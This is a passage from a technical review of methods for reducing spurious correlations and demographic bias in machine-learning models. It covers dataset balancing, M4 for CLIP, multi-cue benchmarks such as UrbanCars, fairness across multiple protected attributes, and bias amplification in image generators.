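Balancing can also interfere with a penalty. For the reviews, the suitable penalty requires the outputs to be independent of Z overall. In the original data, the model can still use writing quality under this penalty. In the balanced data, where 42% of one group and 58% of the other write well, the same penalty discourages any use of quality. In the experiment, models with the penalty were generally more accurate when trained on the original data than on balanced data.

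### Blond hair in CelebA

In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, blond hair is correlated with gender. In the version Schrouff and colleagues used, about half of the people not annotated as male were blond, compared with about 7% of the men. The researchers trained an image network to recognize blond hair and tested it on balanced data.

| Training | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Equalized odds gap |
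|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.791 | 0.314 | 0.243 |
| Balanced data | 0.839 | 0.674 | 0.125 |
| Balanced data, after pre-training on ImageNet | 0.874 | 0.726 | 0.111 |
| Original data with penalty | 0.813 | 0.146 | 0.001 |

Balancing more than doubled worst-group accuracy but left it 16 points below overall accuracy. The researchers then tried to find the cause by elimination. Pre-training on ImageNet should have helped if the network's internal features were the main problem, but it barely changed the equalized odds gap. The penalty had helped with the digits, and it should have helped here too if hair and gender were entangled. With the penalty, the network nearly satisfied equalized odds, but its worst-group accuracy fell to 0.146.

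They infer that another confounder is probably involved, but they do not identify it. None of the other 39 annotated attributes showed a major correlation with blond hair in the balanced data. They suggest that the cause might be a combination of many small effects, or something nobody annotated.

The penalty's results can also be explained without a hidden factor, because the model seems to have answered "not blond" almost every time. If equalized odds nearly holds, accuracy for a given label must be about the same for both genders. The model was therefore right about only some 15% of the people with one of the labels, whatever their gender. Since overall accuracy was 0.813, that label must have been the rarer one, presumably blond. Answering "not blond" almost every time would satisfy equalized odds, and Schrouff and colleagues mention a constant prediction as a possible result of such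 a penalty. The worst-group figure also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.172. The results are consistent with a hidden factor, but they are weak evidence for one.

### Balancing more factors

Balancing V as well, along with any other factor that might matter, is difficult because there are so many combinations to balance. A two-valued label and k two-valued attributes have $2^{k+1}$ combinations, which is 8 for two attributes, 64 for five and 2,048 for ten. The 40 annotated attributes in CelebA, including hair colour, form about 1.1 trillion combinations, so almost all combinations have no picture.

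Examples run out quickly when a developer balances several cues, as in UrbanCars. Of its 8,000 training images, 3,610 show an urban car with an urban background and an urban object, and 10 show a country car with the same surroundings. Balancing the label against both cues by discarding images would mean dropping 3,600 of the 3,610. Doing the same for rural surroundings would leave 800 images in all. To keep every image, the developer would have to give each image in the two rare groups a weight of 181, so that each group of 10 counted as 1,810. A third cue that independently matched the label 95% of the time would reduce the rarest combination to an expected half an image per label, and weighting cannot balance a combination that has no images.

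Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, avoid this growth by balancing pairs. Their algorithm, Multi-Modal Moment Matching or M4, gives each example a weight q. Let $s_k$ be 1 if an example belongs to group k, let $\pi_k$ be the desired share of that group, and let $y_r$ be 1 if label r applies. M4 looks for weights that satisfy

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s_k-\pi_k)\,y_r]\big|\le\epsilon_D\qquad\text{and}\qquad\big|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s_k-\pi_k)]\big|\le\epsilon_R$$

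for every group and every label. The second condition gives each group its desired share of the data, which reduces *representation bias*. The first removes the correlation between each group and each label, or *association bias*. Among the weights that meet these conditions, M4 chooses those closest to a fixed sampling rate. If the conditions conflict, it accepts violations at a cost. It updates its solution one example at a time, so it can handle billions of examples, and the weights then determine which examples to keep.

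With m groups and c labels, M4 needs 2m(c + 1) variables for these conditions. Two groups and 50 labels require 204 variables, although they have more than two quadrillion full combinations. But balancing each label across the groups does not balance the combinations of labels. In Zhao and colleagues' test with corner pixels, each pixel was independent of the group, yet two pixels together identified the group with 80% accuracy. M4 would leave such data unchanged because they already satisfy its conditions. A developer could add every pair of labels as an extra label, but this would raise the number of variables to 5,104, and adding every triple too would raise it to 83,504.

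### What M4 achieved

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used M4 to study CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. They trained over 150 models, each on a billion image–caption pairs, and compared three versions of the data. The first was the original. In the second, they balanced the genders and removed the correlation between gender and occupation. In the third, they also removed correlations between gender and 42 proxies, suggested by a language model, that might link gender to occupation, such as briefcases, scrubs and vacuum cleaners.

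Proxies are included for the same reason as in the example of the children. A model might associate pilots with men even if the training data contain equal numbers of male and female pilots, because cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men in other pictures.

The researchers measured representation bias as the difference between the average probabilities that CLIP gave to "man" and "woman" on about 8,000 ImageNet pictures. Balancing reduced this difference, and adding proxies seemed to reduce it further, particularly in models with large representations trained on a lot of data. Balancing also reduced association bias between gender and occupation, but by less when the proxies were included. The researchers suggest that the extra conditions compete with the original ones when M4 cannot satisfy all of them. They also warn that balancing an incomplete list of proxies can increase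 a model's dependence on gender. Balancing more factors is therefore not necessarily safer, because nobody can know that a list from a language model is complete.

Representation bias depended mainly on the data a model saw last, even when that data made up only the final tenth of training. Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data. Brief retraining on balanced data can therefore correct a general tilt towards one gender, but it does much less to weaken links between gender and particular occupations.

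Balancing improved image classification on average but made the retrieval of matching images and captions worse. This happened because M4 removed many pictures of people, which are rare in the classification tests but common in the retrieval tests. Removing pictures of people at random had the same effect, so the changes had little to do with bias.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also trained SigLIP, a newer relative of CLIP, on ten billion examples after filtering out badly matched captions. Balancing, this time with proxies, no longer reduced quality. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.0% to 77.5%, and retrieval improved slightly. To measure association bias, the researchers showed the model one picture of a man and one of a woman and asked which person had a given occupation. The table gives the percentage-point difference between how often it chose the man and how often it chose the woman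 for the most biased occupation.

| Test pictures | Without balancing | With balancing | Share of bias remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 | 77% |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 | 88% |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 | 72% |

Most of the bias remained in all three sets. These figures cover only the worst occupation, so the average may have improved more. But a difference of 29.9 points still means that the model chooses one gender about 65% of the time when there is no good reason in the pictures to do so.

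M4 also left some of the bias in place in a much simpler setting. On the Adult income data, with sex as the only sensitive attribute, it reduced the gap in positive predictions from 18.6 to 9.1 percentage points, while the error rate rose from 14.5% to 15.6%. Sex was presumably still predictable from other columns, such as a person's role in the household. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing is useful but insufficient, and recommend combining it with changes to the training procedure or to the trained model's predictions.

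Developers already use this kind of filtering in released models. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) filtered a collection of ten billion images for *SigLIP 2* to reduce representation and association bias, and they report improved fairness. They also changed the training objectives and the mixture of languages, so the improvement may not come from the filtering alone.

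## Mitigating one attribute or several at once

A penalty on colour left one network dependent on a green cross instead. To find out how often this kind of substitution happens, Li and colleagues applied 14 existing methods to UrbanCars, where both the background and a second object usually match the type of car. The methods differ in what a developer has to know about the cues:

- *General augmentation and regularization* require no knowledge of the cues. CutMix, for example, pastes part of one training image into another, and spectral decoupling penalizes large output scores.
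- *Targeted augmentation* requires knowing the types of cue, so that the developer can edit them in the training images.
- *Methods with cue labels* require annotations of the background, the object or both in the training images. Group DRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, concentrates training on the combination of label and cue with the highest loss. Domain-independent training fits a separate classifier for each value of the cue.
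- *Methods with pseudo-labels* guess these annotations from the way a first model learns.

The table gives some of the results, in per cent and percentage points. Last Layer Ensemble is Li and colleagues' own method. The last column is calculated from the other figures and shows what the accuracy would be if all four combinations of common and uncommon cues were equally frequent.

| Method | Cue labels in training | Accuracy on training distribution | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap | Accuracy with equal frequencies |
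|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 | 74 |
| CutMix | None | 96.6 | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 | 63 |
| Spectral decoupling | None | 97.3 | −15.0 | −3.6 | −36.1 | 84 |
| Targeted augmentation | None | 96.8 | −16.0 | +0.4 | −19.4 | 88 |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0 | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 | 75 |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7 | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 | 74 |
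| Group DRO | Both | 91.6 | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 | 84 |
| Domain-independent | Background | 94.7 | +2.2 | −27.0 | −25.2 | 83 |
| Domain-independent | Object | 94.2 | −36.1 | +2.8 | −35.8 | 77 |
| Domain-independent | Both | 89.0 | −2.2 | −1.0 | +0.4 | 88 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | None | 96.7 | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 | 94 |

With labels for one cue, group DRO reduced the gap for that cue but more than doubled the gap for the other cue. Its accuracy with equal frequencies stayed at 74% to 75%, so it mostly moved errors from one set of images to another. A method can enlarge the other gap and still be an improvement overall, as domain-independent training was. With background labels, it raised accuracy on images where both cues are uncommon from 28% to about 70%.

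CutMix did do more harm than good. It tripled the background gap, and accuracy fell to 10% where both cues were uncommon.

Using labels for both cues removed most of the trade-off between them but lowered accuracy on the training distribution. Accuracy fell most with a method that reduces every combination to the number of images in the rarest one. On UrbanCars, this leaves ten images in each of eight combinations, and accuracy was 71.1%.

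Even the methods that trained without cue labels used them indirectly. Li and colleagues chose when to stop training based on worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires labels for both cues.

### Why the other gap grows

A gap can grow even if the model doesn't rely more on the remaining cue. When only the object is uncommon, the car's shape and the background both point to the right answer and together outweigh the object. If a method removes the background's influence, only the shape counteracts the object.

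The earlier normal-curve calculation for UrbanCars gives a rough size for this effect. It implies that, on average, the shape contributes about 1.01 standard deviations of evidence for the right answer, while the background adds or subtracts 0.74 and the object 0.65. With a common background and an uncommon object, the total is 1.10, which corresponds to the measured accuracy of 86.4%. Removing the background's contribution would lower the total to 0.36 and accuracy to 64%.

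The predicted object gap is then −30 points, although the object's weight has not changed. The measured gaps were −26.9 for group DRO and −27.0 for domain-independent training. If a method removes the object's influence instead, the predicted background gap is −33, and the measured gaps were −31.4 and −36.1. Most of the apparently new dependence in these networks could therefore have been present before mitigation but masked by the other cue.

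The weight on the remaining cue can also actually increase. If two cues are near-copies, the remaining one takes over the removed cue's weight. With independent cues and unlimited data, logistic regression gives each cue the same weight whether or not the other is present. But a network that fits every training example can behave more like the max-margin classifier, in which the available features must together reach a certain total score. In the earlier example, where the signal contributed 1 and each of two cues 0.8, the signal supplied 38% of the score and each cue 31%. With one cue removed, the signal has to supply 56% and the other cue 44%.

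### Watermarks, textures and backgrounds

On ImageNet, Li and colleagues tested three natural cues: the watermark found on many pictures of cartons, the texture of objects, and the background. They retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50. The watermark gap is the change in accuracy after adding a watermark to every test image, and the carton gap is that change for cartons alone. The texture gap is measured on images repainted in another style, and the background gap on images with mismatched backgrounds.

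| Training | Accuracy | Watermark gap | Carton gap | Texture gap | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.4 | −25.4 | +30 | −69.4 | −5.2 |
| Watermark augmentation | 76.3 | −5.8 | +14 | −69.3 | −5.3 |
| Texture augmentation | 75.9 | −25.9 | +36 | −64.0 | −5.7 |
| Background augmentation | 76.0 | −25.0 | +36 | −68.4 | −4.7 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 76.3 | −6.2 | +10 | −61.0 | −3.8 |

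Each augmentation reduced reliance on the cue it targeted but increased at least one other gap. Li and colleagues explain that repainting an image to change its texture leaves the watermark visible or makes it stand out more.

However, the increases were much smaller than on UrbanCars. The watermark and background gaps grew by half a point at most. The carton gap rose from 30 to 36 points, but ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so this is a difference of three images. These results show that fixing one natural cue does not fix the others, but they are weak evidence that it makes the others worse. Retraining only the last layer may also have limited the changes.

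### Five methods on COCO and imSitu

Zhao and colleagues compared five methods by their effect on bias amplification, for single attributes and for combinations:

- Oversampling repeats pictures until each single attribute is roughly balanced between men and women.
- Corpus constraints, from the 2017 imSitu paper, adjust the predictions to keep the gender shares close to those in the training set.
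- Adversarial training adds a second network that tries to detect gender, and trains the main network to prevent this.
- Domain-independent training fits separate classifiers for women and men.
- Data repair drops training examples to weaken spurious correlations.

In the table, "single" is BiasAmp_MALS, with its sign, and "all sets" is Multi_MALS, with absolute values. Precision is the mean average precision.

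| Method | COCO precision | COCO single | COCO all sets | imSitu precision | imSitu single | imSitu all sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 53.4 | −0.6 | 14.5 | 67.1 | 2.5 | 37.5 |
| Oversampling | 51.5 | 1.1 | 14.0 | 66.3 | −4.5 | 35.8 |
| Corpus constraints | 50.7 | 3.8 | 14.9 | 54.7 | −1.4 | 35.4 |
| Adversarial training | 59.0 | −0.7 | 17.1 | 58.1 | 4.1 | 38.7 |
| Domain-independent | 56.1 | 0.4 | 12.6 | 69.6 | 10.2 | 37.5 |
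| Data repair | 48.5 | 0.3 | 17.2 | 62.3 | −1.8 | 16.2 |

No method was best by every metric on both datasets. On COCO, data repair moved the single-attribute score from −0.6 to 0.3, the value closest to zero, but raised the score for all sets from 14.5 to 17.2. On imSitu, data repair had by far the lowest score for all sets. Domain-independent training had the lowest score for all sets on COCO, but on imSitu it left that score unchanged and raised the single-attribute score from 2.5 to 10.2.

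The directional scores change the ranking again. Domain-independent training scored 0.0 from attributes to group on both datasets. This was almost inevitable, because the model received the person's true group at test time and so made no group prediction for the objects to influence. Corpus constraints, which were designed to limit amplification, nearly doubled the attributes-to-group score on imSitu, from 20.6 to 40.7.

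The evidence that data repair helps with single attributes but harms combinations is weak. The change from −0.6 to 0.3 is an average of increases and decreases that partly cancel, and the margin of error for standard training is ±0.3. The score for combinations depends heavily on chance when each combination appears in few pictures, and data repair reduces the number of training pictures. This could have affected the increase on COCO and perhaps the large drop on imSitu. But the comparison does show that a single-attribute score near zero does not guarantee a low score for combinations.

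### Two protected attributes in tabular data

The same problem affects decisions about loans or parole, where the law may forbid discrimination by several attributes, known as *protected attributes*. In *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023) applied 11 fairness methods to five datasets, each with two protected attributes, such as sex and race. They used four types of model and three fairness metrics, and repeated every experiment 20 times.

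When a method targeted only one attribute, fairness for the other decreased in 57.5% of cases on average, and in 88.3% for the worst method. A method with no effect on the second attribute would appear to reduce its fairness about half of the time, so the 57.5% average is only weak evidence of harm. Stronger evidence is that the decrease was large and statistically significant in 29.1% of cases on average, and in up to 69.2%.

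One of the methods, reject option classification, changes uncertain decisions so that the disadvantaged group gets favourable outcomes and the advantaged group gets unfavourable ones. When it is used to reduce bias by sex, the uncertain cases tend to be white women and non-white men, who each have one advantage and one disadvantage. The method then favours white women over non-white men, which widens the racial gap.

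Suppose a model approves 50% of white men, 40% of non-white men, 30% of white women and 20% of non-white women, and the four subgroups are equally large. The gap is 20 points by sex and 10 by race. If a mitigation method raises the approval rate for white women to 40% and lowers the rate for non-white men to 30%, the gap by sex falls to 10 points but the gap by race rises to 20. *Intersectional fairness*, which Chen and colleagues measure as the largest difference between any two subgroups, does not improve, because white men are still 30 points ahead of non-white women.

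Chen and colleagues also found less harm to the second attribute where the two attributes were more positively correlated, with a coefficient of −0.64 for this relationship. This makes sense in theory, because two identical attributes would benefit equally from any correction. But the attributes in these datasets were almost uncorrelated, with coefficients between −0.07 and 0.10. Two datasets with nearly the same correlation between attributes, about −0.015, had harm rates of around 70% and 50%.

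Methods that handled both attributes together did better, though not uniformly. Three of them improved intersectional fairness in at least 90% of the cases:

- MAAT, which combines models trained for fairness with one trained for performance, succeeded in 98.3%.
- FairMask, which replaces the protected attributes in the test data with values predicted from other features, succeeded in 93.3%.
- Reweighting, the joint balancing described earlier, succeeded in 90.0%.

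Reject option classification improved it in only 6.7%.

Covering a second attribute hardly affected accuracy, raising the average loss from 2.1% to 2.4%. The average loss in F1 score roughly doubled, from 0.8% to 1.7%, and Chen and colleagues conclude that researchers should not report accuracy alone. However, more than two thirds of that increase came from a single method, prejudice remover, whose loss rose from 3.4% to 10.4%. For the other methods, covering the second attribute added little to the loss in either accuracy or F1 score.

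A newer method, *FairRF* (d'Aloisio, Hort and colleagues, 2026), lets the developer choose the compromise between accuracy and demographic parity. It runs an evolutionary search over random forests. Each candidate is a set of model settings plus a percentage of protected-attribute values to flip in the training data, for example from male to female. The search keeps and recombines the candidates that score best on the two measures. After 25 generations, it returns all the models that no other candidate beats on both. Flipping half of the values turns the recorded attribute into noise, and flipping more than half reverses its link with the label.

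On three datasets with two protected attributes, FairRF produced more of these undominated solutions than FairHOME, the leading earlier method, for every combination of metrics. Two details weaken the comparison. For demographic parity, the paper defines one of its two kinds of intersectional metric as the average rate of positive predictions. A model can improve this metric by approving fewer people, and FairRF did tend to find fewer of the true positives. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the search scores candidates on validation data or test data, and scoring them on test data would make the results look too good.

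FairRF needs the protected attributes as two-valued labels. It therefore cannot search for unfairness towards a group that nobody has recorded.

### Separating attributes that are correlated

For image networks, one approach is to store each attribute in its own part of the representation and prevent those parts from sharing information. The obvious way is to minimize the *mutual information* between the parts, which is zero when they are statistically independent. But *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) shows that this fails when the attributes are correlated. If smiling and gender are correlated in the data, two independent parts cannot both describe their attributes accurately.

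They instead require independence among examples that share an attribute. With $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the attributes and $z_1$ and $z_2$ for the parts that represent them, the conditions are

$$I(z_1;z_2\mid s_1)=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad I(z_1;z_2\mid s_2)=0$$

where I is mutual information. This allows $z_1$ to reveal gender to the extent that smiling itself does, but no further. If $s_1$ is the label and $z_2$ fully captures the group, the first condition implies equalized odds.

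Funke and colleagues illustrate the difference with two noisy measurements of two quantities whose correlation is 0.8. The table shows how much of the quantities' variation a linear model explains.

| Training | Correlation 0.8 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Independent parts | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Conditionally independent parts | 90.9% | 90.9% |

The standard model estimates each quantity partly from the measurement of the other. This reduces noise while the two quantities are correlated but adds errors when the correlation disappears. The conditional version estimates each quantity only from its own measurement, which lowers its score by one point on the training distribution.

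In a neural network, nobody can solve for these conditions directly, so the method trains a second network alongside the first:

1. The main network turns each image into a list of numbers, divides the list into one part per attribute, and predicts each attribute from its own part.
2. From each batch, the algorithm selects the examples that share a value of one attribute, such as all the smiling faces.
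3. Among these, it combines the smiling part of one face with the remaining parts of another.
4. The second network tries to tell the recombined lists from the original ones, and the main network trains to make this impossible.

If nobody can tell them apart, the parts are independent within that selection. The algorithm repeats this for each value of each attribute.

On CelebA portraits with a correlation of 0.8 between being male and smiling, the standard network misclassified 49% of the non-smiling men, and the conditional method misclassified 25%. The improvement is large, but the error rate is still high. The method also helped when only some of the images had labels for each attribute.

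Ten two-valued attributes would require only 20 selections, whereas joint balancing must handle every combination. But the image experiments involved only two attributes at a time, so they do not show how well this works with ten. The developer must know which attributes matter, have labels for them, and decide which correlations the model should ignore. The shuffling works only for attributes with separate categories, not for continuous ones such as exact age.

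### Supplying the cues and then taking them away

*Generalized Multi-Bias Mitigation*, the method of Dwivedi and colleagues, also needs a label for every cue during training. It has two stages. In the first, a separate network learns to recognize each cue. For each image, the method adds the cue networks' internal features $b_j$ to the main network's features h before classification:

$$h'=h+\sum_j\alpha_j b_j$$

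The weights $\alpha_j$ sum to one and are larger for cue features that point in a similar direction to h. A likely reason this helps is that the cue networks already supply the colour or the make-up, so the main network can reduce the remaining errors only by representing something else.

In the second stage, the method drops the cue networks' contribution and trains the main network on its own features. It takes the part of each $b_j$ that is perpendicular to h,

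$$l_j=b_j-\frac{h\cdot b_j}{\|h\|^2}\,h$$

and adds a penalty on $\sum_j(\nabla_h L\cdot l_j)^2$, where L is the classification loss. The penalty is large when a small step in the direction of a cue would change the loss, so it discourages the network from using that direction. The finished model needs no cue labels and is no larger than a standard one.

On handwritten digits with coloured strokes and backgrounds, the method achieved these accuracies on test data without the correlations, in per cent:

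| Share of training images in which a colour matches the digit | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 82.5 | 57.9 | 25.5 |
| BAdd | 95.6 | 89.0 | 69.5 |
| Generalized Multi-Bias Mitigation | 96.1 | 91.5 | 74.6 |

BAdd, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, already achieved most of the improvement at 99%. On CelebA, the new method recognized gender correctly in 92.0% of the faces where make-up was a misleading cue, compared with 84.7% after standard training. On COCO photographs where sports or outdoor objects were misleading cues to gender, accuracy rose from 64.6% to 83.9%.

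Dwivedi and colleagues overstate the result when they describe it as provable invariance to the known cues. A penalty with a weight of 0.01 discourages the model from using a cue but does not prevent it, and accuracy still fell by more than 20 points as the correlation in the training data rose from 90% to 99%. They acknowledge that the method has trouble with cues that are almost inseparable from the label, such as make-up and gender, and that many real datasets lack the necessary annotations.

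### Finding the relevant cues among many annotations

Hospitals often record dozens of attributes without knowing which ones act as cues. *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal* (Zheng and Makar, 2022) presents a method for this situation. The method extends the one in *Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021), which combines weighting with a penalty but assumes a single, known cue with two values.

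Zheng and Makar give the example of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The quality of the camera and the patient's sex both directly affect the photograph, so the model can use them as cues. A diet high in sugar can cause the disease, but it probably does not change the photograph in any other way. Zheng and Makar prove that it is enough to make the label independent of the attributes that directly affect the image. This can greatly reduce the data needed. If only three of ten two-valued attributes directly affect the image, there are 16 combinations of label and attributes to balance instead of 2,048.

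Two statistical tests identify these attributes:

1. Discard an attribute if it is independent of the label once all the other attributes are known.
2. Keep a remaining attribute only if it is related to the image once the label and the other attributes are known.

The second test is unreliable on raw images because they contain too many numbers. Zheng and Makar therefore train a network on one part of the data to predict all the attributes from the image. They then run the test on the other part, using the network's output in place of the image.

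They then weight the examples. The algorithm makes a copy of the data with the labels shuffled, which breaks any link between label and attributes, and trains a classifier to distinguish the copy from the original. An example's weight is

$$u=\frac{P(\text{shuffled}\mid v,y)}{P(\text{original}\mid v,y)}$$

where v stands for its attributes and y for its label. For the women cooking in the earlier forty pictures, this gives 10/12, the same weight as in joint balancing. The advantage of the classifier is that it also works for attributes with many values or continuous ones. A penalty on what remains of the cues completes the training.

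Zheng and Makar report good results on a partly simulated benchmark and a medical task, with and without a change in distribution. But the guarantee holds only if the label and cues do not cause each other, although they may be correlated. This rules out cases such as sex and breast cancer. The guarantee also requires the training data to contain every combination of label and relevant cue that would occur if they were independent.

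The tests can also miss cues. If two recorded attributes always agree, neither adds information about the label once the other is known, so the first test discards both. The tests may miss weak cues too, because Zheng and Makar use a strict significance threshold of 0.001 to limit false discoveries. A test that examines attributes individually may overlook six weak cues that together can overturn a prediction. The tests also cannot select an attribute that nobody recorded.

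### Knowing only the types of cue

Li and colleagues designed *Last Layer Ensemble* for large datasets with unlabelled cues, where the developer knows what kinds of cue there are. The method requires a way to alter each kind, such as pasting in new backgrounds or adding watermarks.

Training one network on all the altered images together can fail, because an alteration that reduces the network's reliance on one cue may increase its reliance on another. Last Layer Ensemble therefore uses one shared network with several last layers. One trains on the original images, and each of the others trains on one type of alteration. A further layer learns to recognize the type of alteration. The method uses this layer to estimate which type of change is present in a new image, and gives more weight to the corresponding last layer.

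When Li and colleagues replaced the recognition step with a plain average of the last layers on ImageNet, the watermark gap grew from −6.2 to −17.8 points. A single last layer trained on all the alterations did about as well as the full method on watermarks, with a gap of −6.7 points, but worse on textures and backgrounds.

On UrbanCars, the method had the highest accuracy in the table with equal frequencies, 94%, and it avoided the loss that came with using labels for both cues. But the test conditions closely resembled the alterations used in training. On ImageNet, the method reduced the texture gap by 8.4 points on images repainted through style transfer, which it also used in training. On ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic and other renditions of objects, it reduced the gap by only 1.3 points. The method's success may therefore depend on anticipating the exact form of a change, not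 just its general type.

It is also harder to apply to people than to cars. A background is easy to replace, but changing someone's apparent gender requires realistic edits like those Hirota and colleagues made with an image generator.

### Without labels or known types

Methods that use pseudo-labels try to do without either kind of knowledge. One of them, Just Train Twice (JTT), gives more weight to the images that a briefly trained first model got wrong, on the assumption that the cue is misleading in those images.

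With two cues, the result depends on how long the first model is trained. After one epoch on UrbanCars, it relied mainly on the background. JTT then reduced the background gap from −15.3 to −8.1 points, but the object gap grew from −11.2 to −13.3. After two epochs, the first model relied on the object as much as the background, and JTT had the opposite effect. The background gap grew to −23.3 and the object gap shrank to −5.3. EIIL, which uses a briefly trained model to divide the data into artificial environments, showed the same reversal.

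Reweighting by one cue leaves the other intact. In the training set, the object matches the car in 95% of the images with an uncommon background, the same share as in the rest, so giving these images more weight makes the background less useful without changing how useful the object is.

DebiAN, which trains both models together instead of keeping the first one fixed, left the gaps almost unchanged. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues found that all four pseudo-label methods they tested widened the watermark gap. EIIL widened it the most, from −25.4 to −33.5 points, and reduced ordinary accuracy from 76.4% to 71.6%.

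They also cite a theoretical result that no method can remove shortcuts without some assumption beyond the data. If a car's shape and its background both match the label, the training examples alone do not determine which one the label refers to. Pseudo-label methods assume that a network learns the unwanted cue first. This is risky, as Kuang and colleagues showed when one such method lowered accuracy on data with little or no bias.

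Spectral decoupling, which penalizes large outputs, instead assumes that limiting a model's confidence helps it learn more features. Training normally slows once a few easy features predict the label confidently. On UrbanCars, the method reduced the combined gap from −69.2 to −36.1 points, more than any pseudo-label method did, without widening either single gap. On ImageNet, where Li and colleagues retrained only the last layer, it changed no gap by more than 0.7 points.

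## Correlated attributes in large pretrained models

The measurements so far compare a model with annotated training data. Large pretrained models learn from billions of pictures or pages from the web, and nobody has recorded who appears in them or what those people are doing. There is also no fixed list of labels, since a user can ask an image generator for an engineer, a tired engineer or an engineer on a boat. To test whether such a model amplifies a correlation, a researcher must decide which training examples correspond to the request, then estimate the correlation among them, usually with another model that guesses each person's gender. The baseline is therefore an estimate, and the measured amplification depends heavily on how the researcher makes that estimate.

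### Captions that mention gender

In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), Seshadri, Singh and Elazar compared the 2022 image generators Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 with their training data from LAION, a public collection that includes 2.3 billion pictures with English captions. For each of 62 occupations, they sampled 500 training pictures whose captions mention the occupation and generated 500 pictures for each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They used CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, to estimate each person's gender, and dropped unclear cases.

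If women make up T per cent of the training pictures and G per cent of the generated ones, amplification for that occupation is

$$A=|G-50|-|T-50|$$

"The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation" gives an example in which women are 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% of those in the generated images, an amplification of 15 percentage points. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, amplification averaged 12.57 points across occupations and prompts. This average excludes occupations that leaned towards one gender in the training images and towards the other in the generated images.

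Much of this average comes from how people write captions. About 60% of the captions state the person's gender, and they do so more often when the gender is unusual for the job. Captions gave the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. Pictures with neutral captions therefore show a smaller share of women than the rest. If 20% of the mechanics were women, women would make up only about 10% of those with neutral captions. Among the engineers, women are 40% where the caption states a gender and 10% where it does not. The prompt "engineer" resembles the neutral captions, so a generator that had learned the data perfectly would produce 10% women and still score 15 points.

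Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with training pictures whose captions were closer to the prompts. They removed captions that state a gender, picked the 500 captions most similar to each prompt, or did both. Similarity matters because a random caption containing the word "president" may refer to the head of a company, while the generator mostly produces pictures of heads of state.

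| Training pictures used as the baseline | Amplification, version 1.4 | Amplification, version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any caption with the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| No stated gender | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 | 3.59 |

Matching removed about two thirds of the apparent amplification. The remainder varied with the prompt. For version 1.4, it was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of", and it was statistically indistinguishable from zero for two of the four prompts.

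The researchers then used the training captions as prompts, and average amplification fell to 0.68 points. This figure understates what the model adds on its own, because many captions specify a gender, and the generated images matched it in 98% of those cases. For captions that state no gender, amplification was 2.05 points, which is a better estimate of the model's own contribution. It may be this small partly because a generator samples images at random, so it doesn't have to produce the more likely answer every time, as a classifier does.

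These results explain the gap of 12.57 points, but somebody who types "engineer" still sees a smaller share of women than appears in the training pictures of engineers. Whether to call this amplification depends on whether the baseline should be all the engineers in the data or only those whose captions resemble the prompt.

*DefaultShift* (2026) uses reference models, rather than training data, as the baseline for generators that their developers have modified to work faster. On 32 occupation prompts, gender bias grew by 0.070 in a version called Turbo, stayed about the same in two others, and fell by 0.026 in a fourth. This comparison can show how much bias the acceleration added, but a score of zero would not rule out that the reference model had amplified the bias in its own training data.

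### What predicts bias in CLIP models

Comparing many models trained on different data is another way to work around the missing baseline. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) examined 131 CLIP models with 55 architectures, trained on 26 datasets. The models ranged from 102 million to 5 billion parameters and included the nine original models from 2021.

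The cosine between CLIP's representations of two items, such as a picture and a word, measures how similar they are. Ghate and colleagues used this to test whether a model associates one set of things, X, with pleasantness more than another set, Y. With A for pleasant words or pictures and B for unpleasant ones, the association of a single item w is

$$s(w)=\text{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\text{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

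and the effect size is

$$d=\frac{\text{mean}_{x\in X}\,s(x)-\text{mean}_{y\in Y}\,s(y)}{\text{standard deviation of } s \text{ over } X\cup Y}$$

The 26 tests compared flowers with insects, musical instruments with weapons, European Americans with African Americans, women with men, and young people with old people, using pictures, text or both. In 79% of the 3,406 results, d was positive, meaning the model's bias was in the same direction as people's in psychological tests.

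The training dataset was the only significant predictor of d. Architecture, model size and dataset size had no significant effect. For seven families of datasets, d was 0.31 to 0.40 higher than for models trained on CC12M, a set of 12 million image-caption pairs. It was 0.61 higher for the DFN family, for which a neural network had selected the pairs. Ghate and colleagues suggest that CC12M produced less bias because its makers had replaced people's names in the captions with a generic word for a person.

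These coefficients average over all 26 tests, eight of which compare flowers with insects or instruments with weapons, so part of the 0.61 may reflect a stronger preference for flowers. The comparison is also observational, and the datasets differ in many ways. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' experiments with balanced data are better evidence of cause because they deliberately changed the correlations in CLIP's training set.

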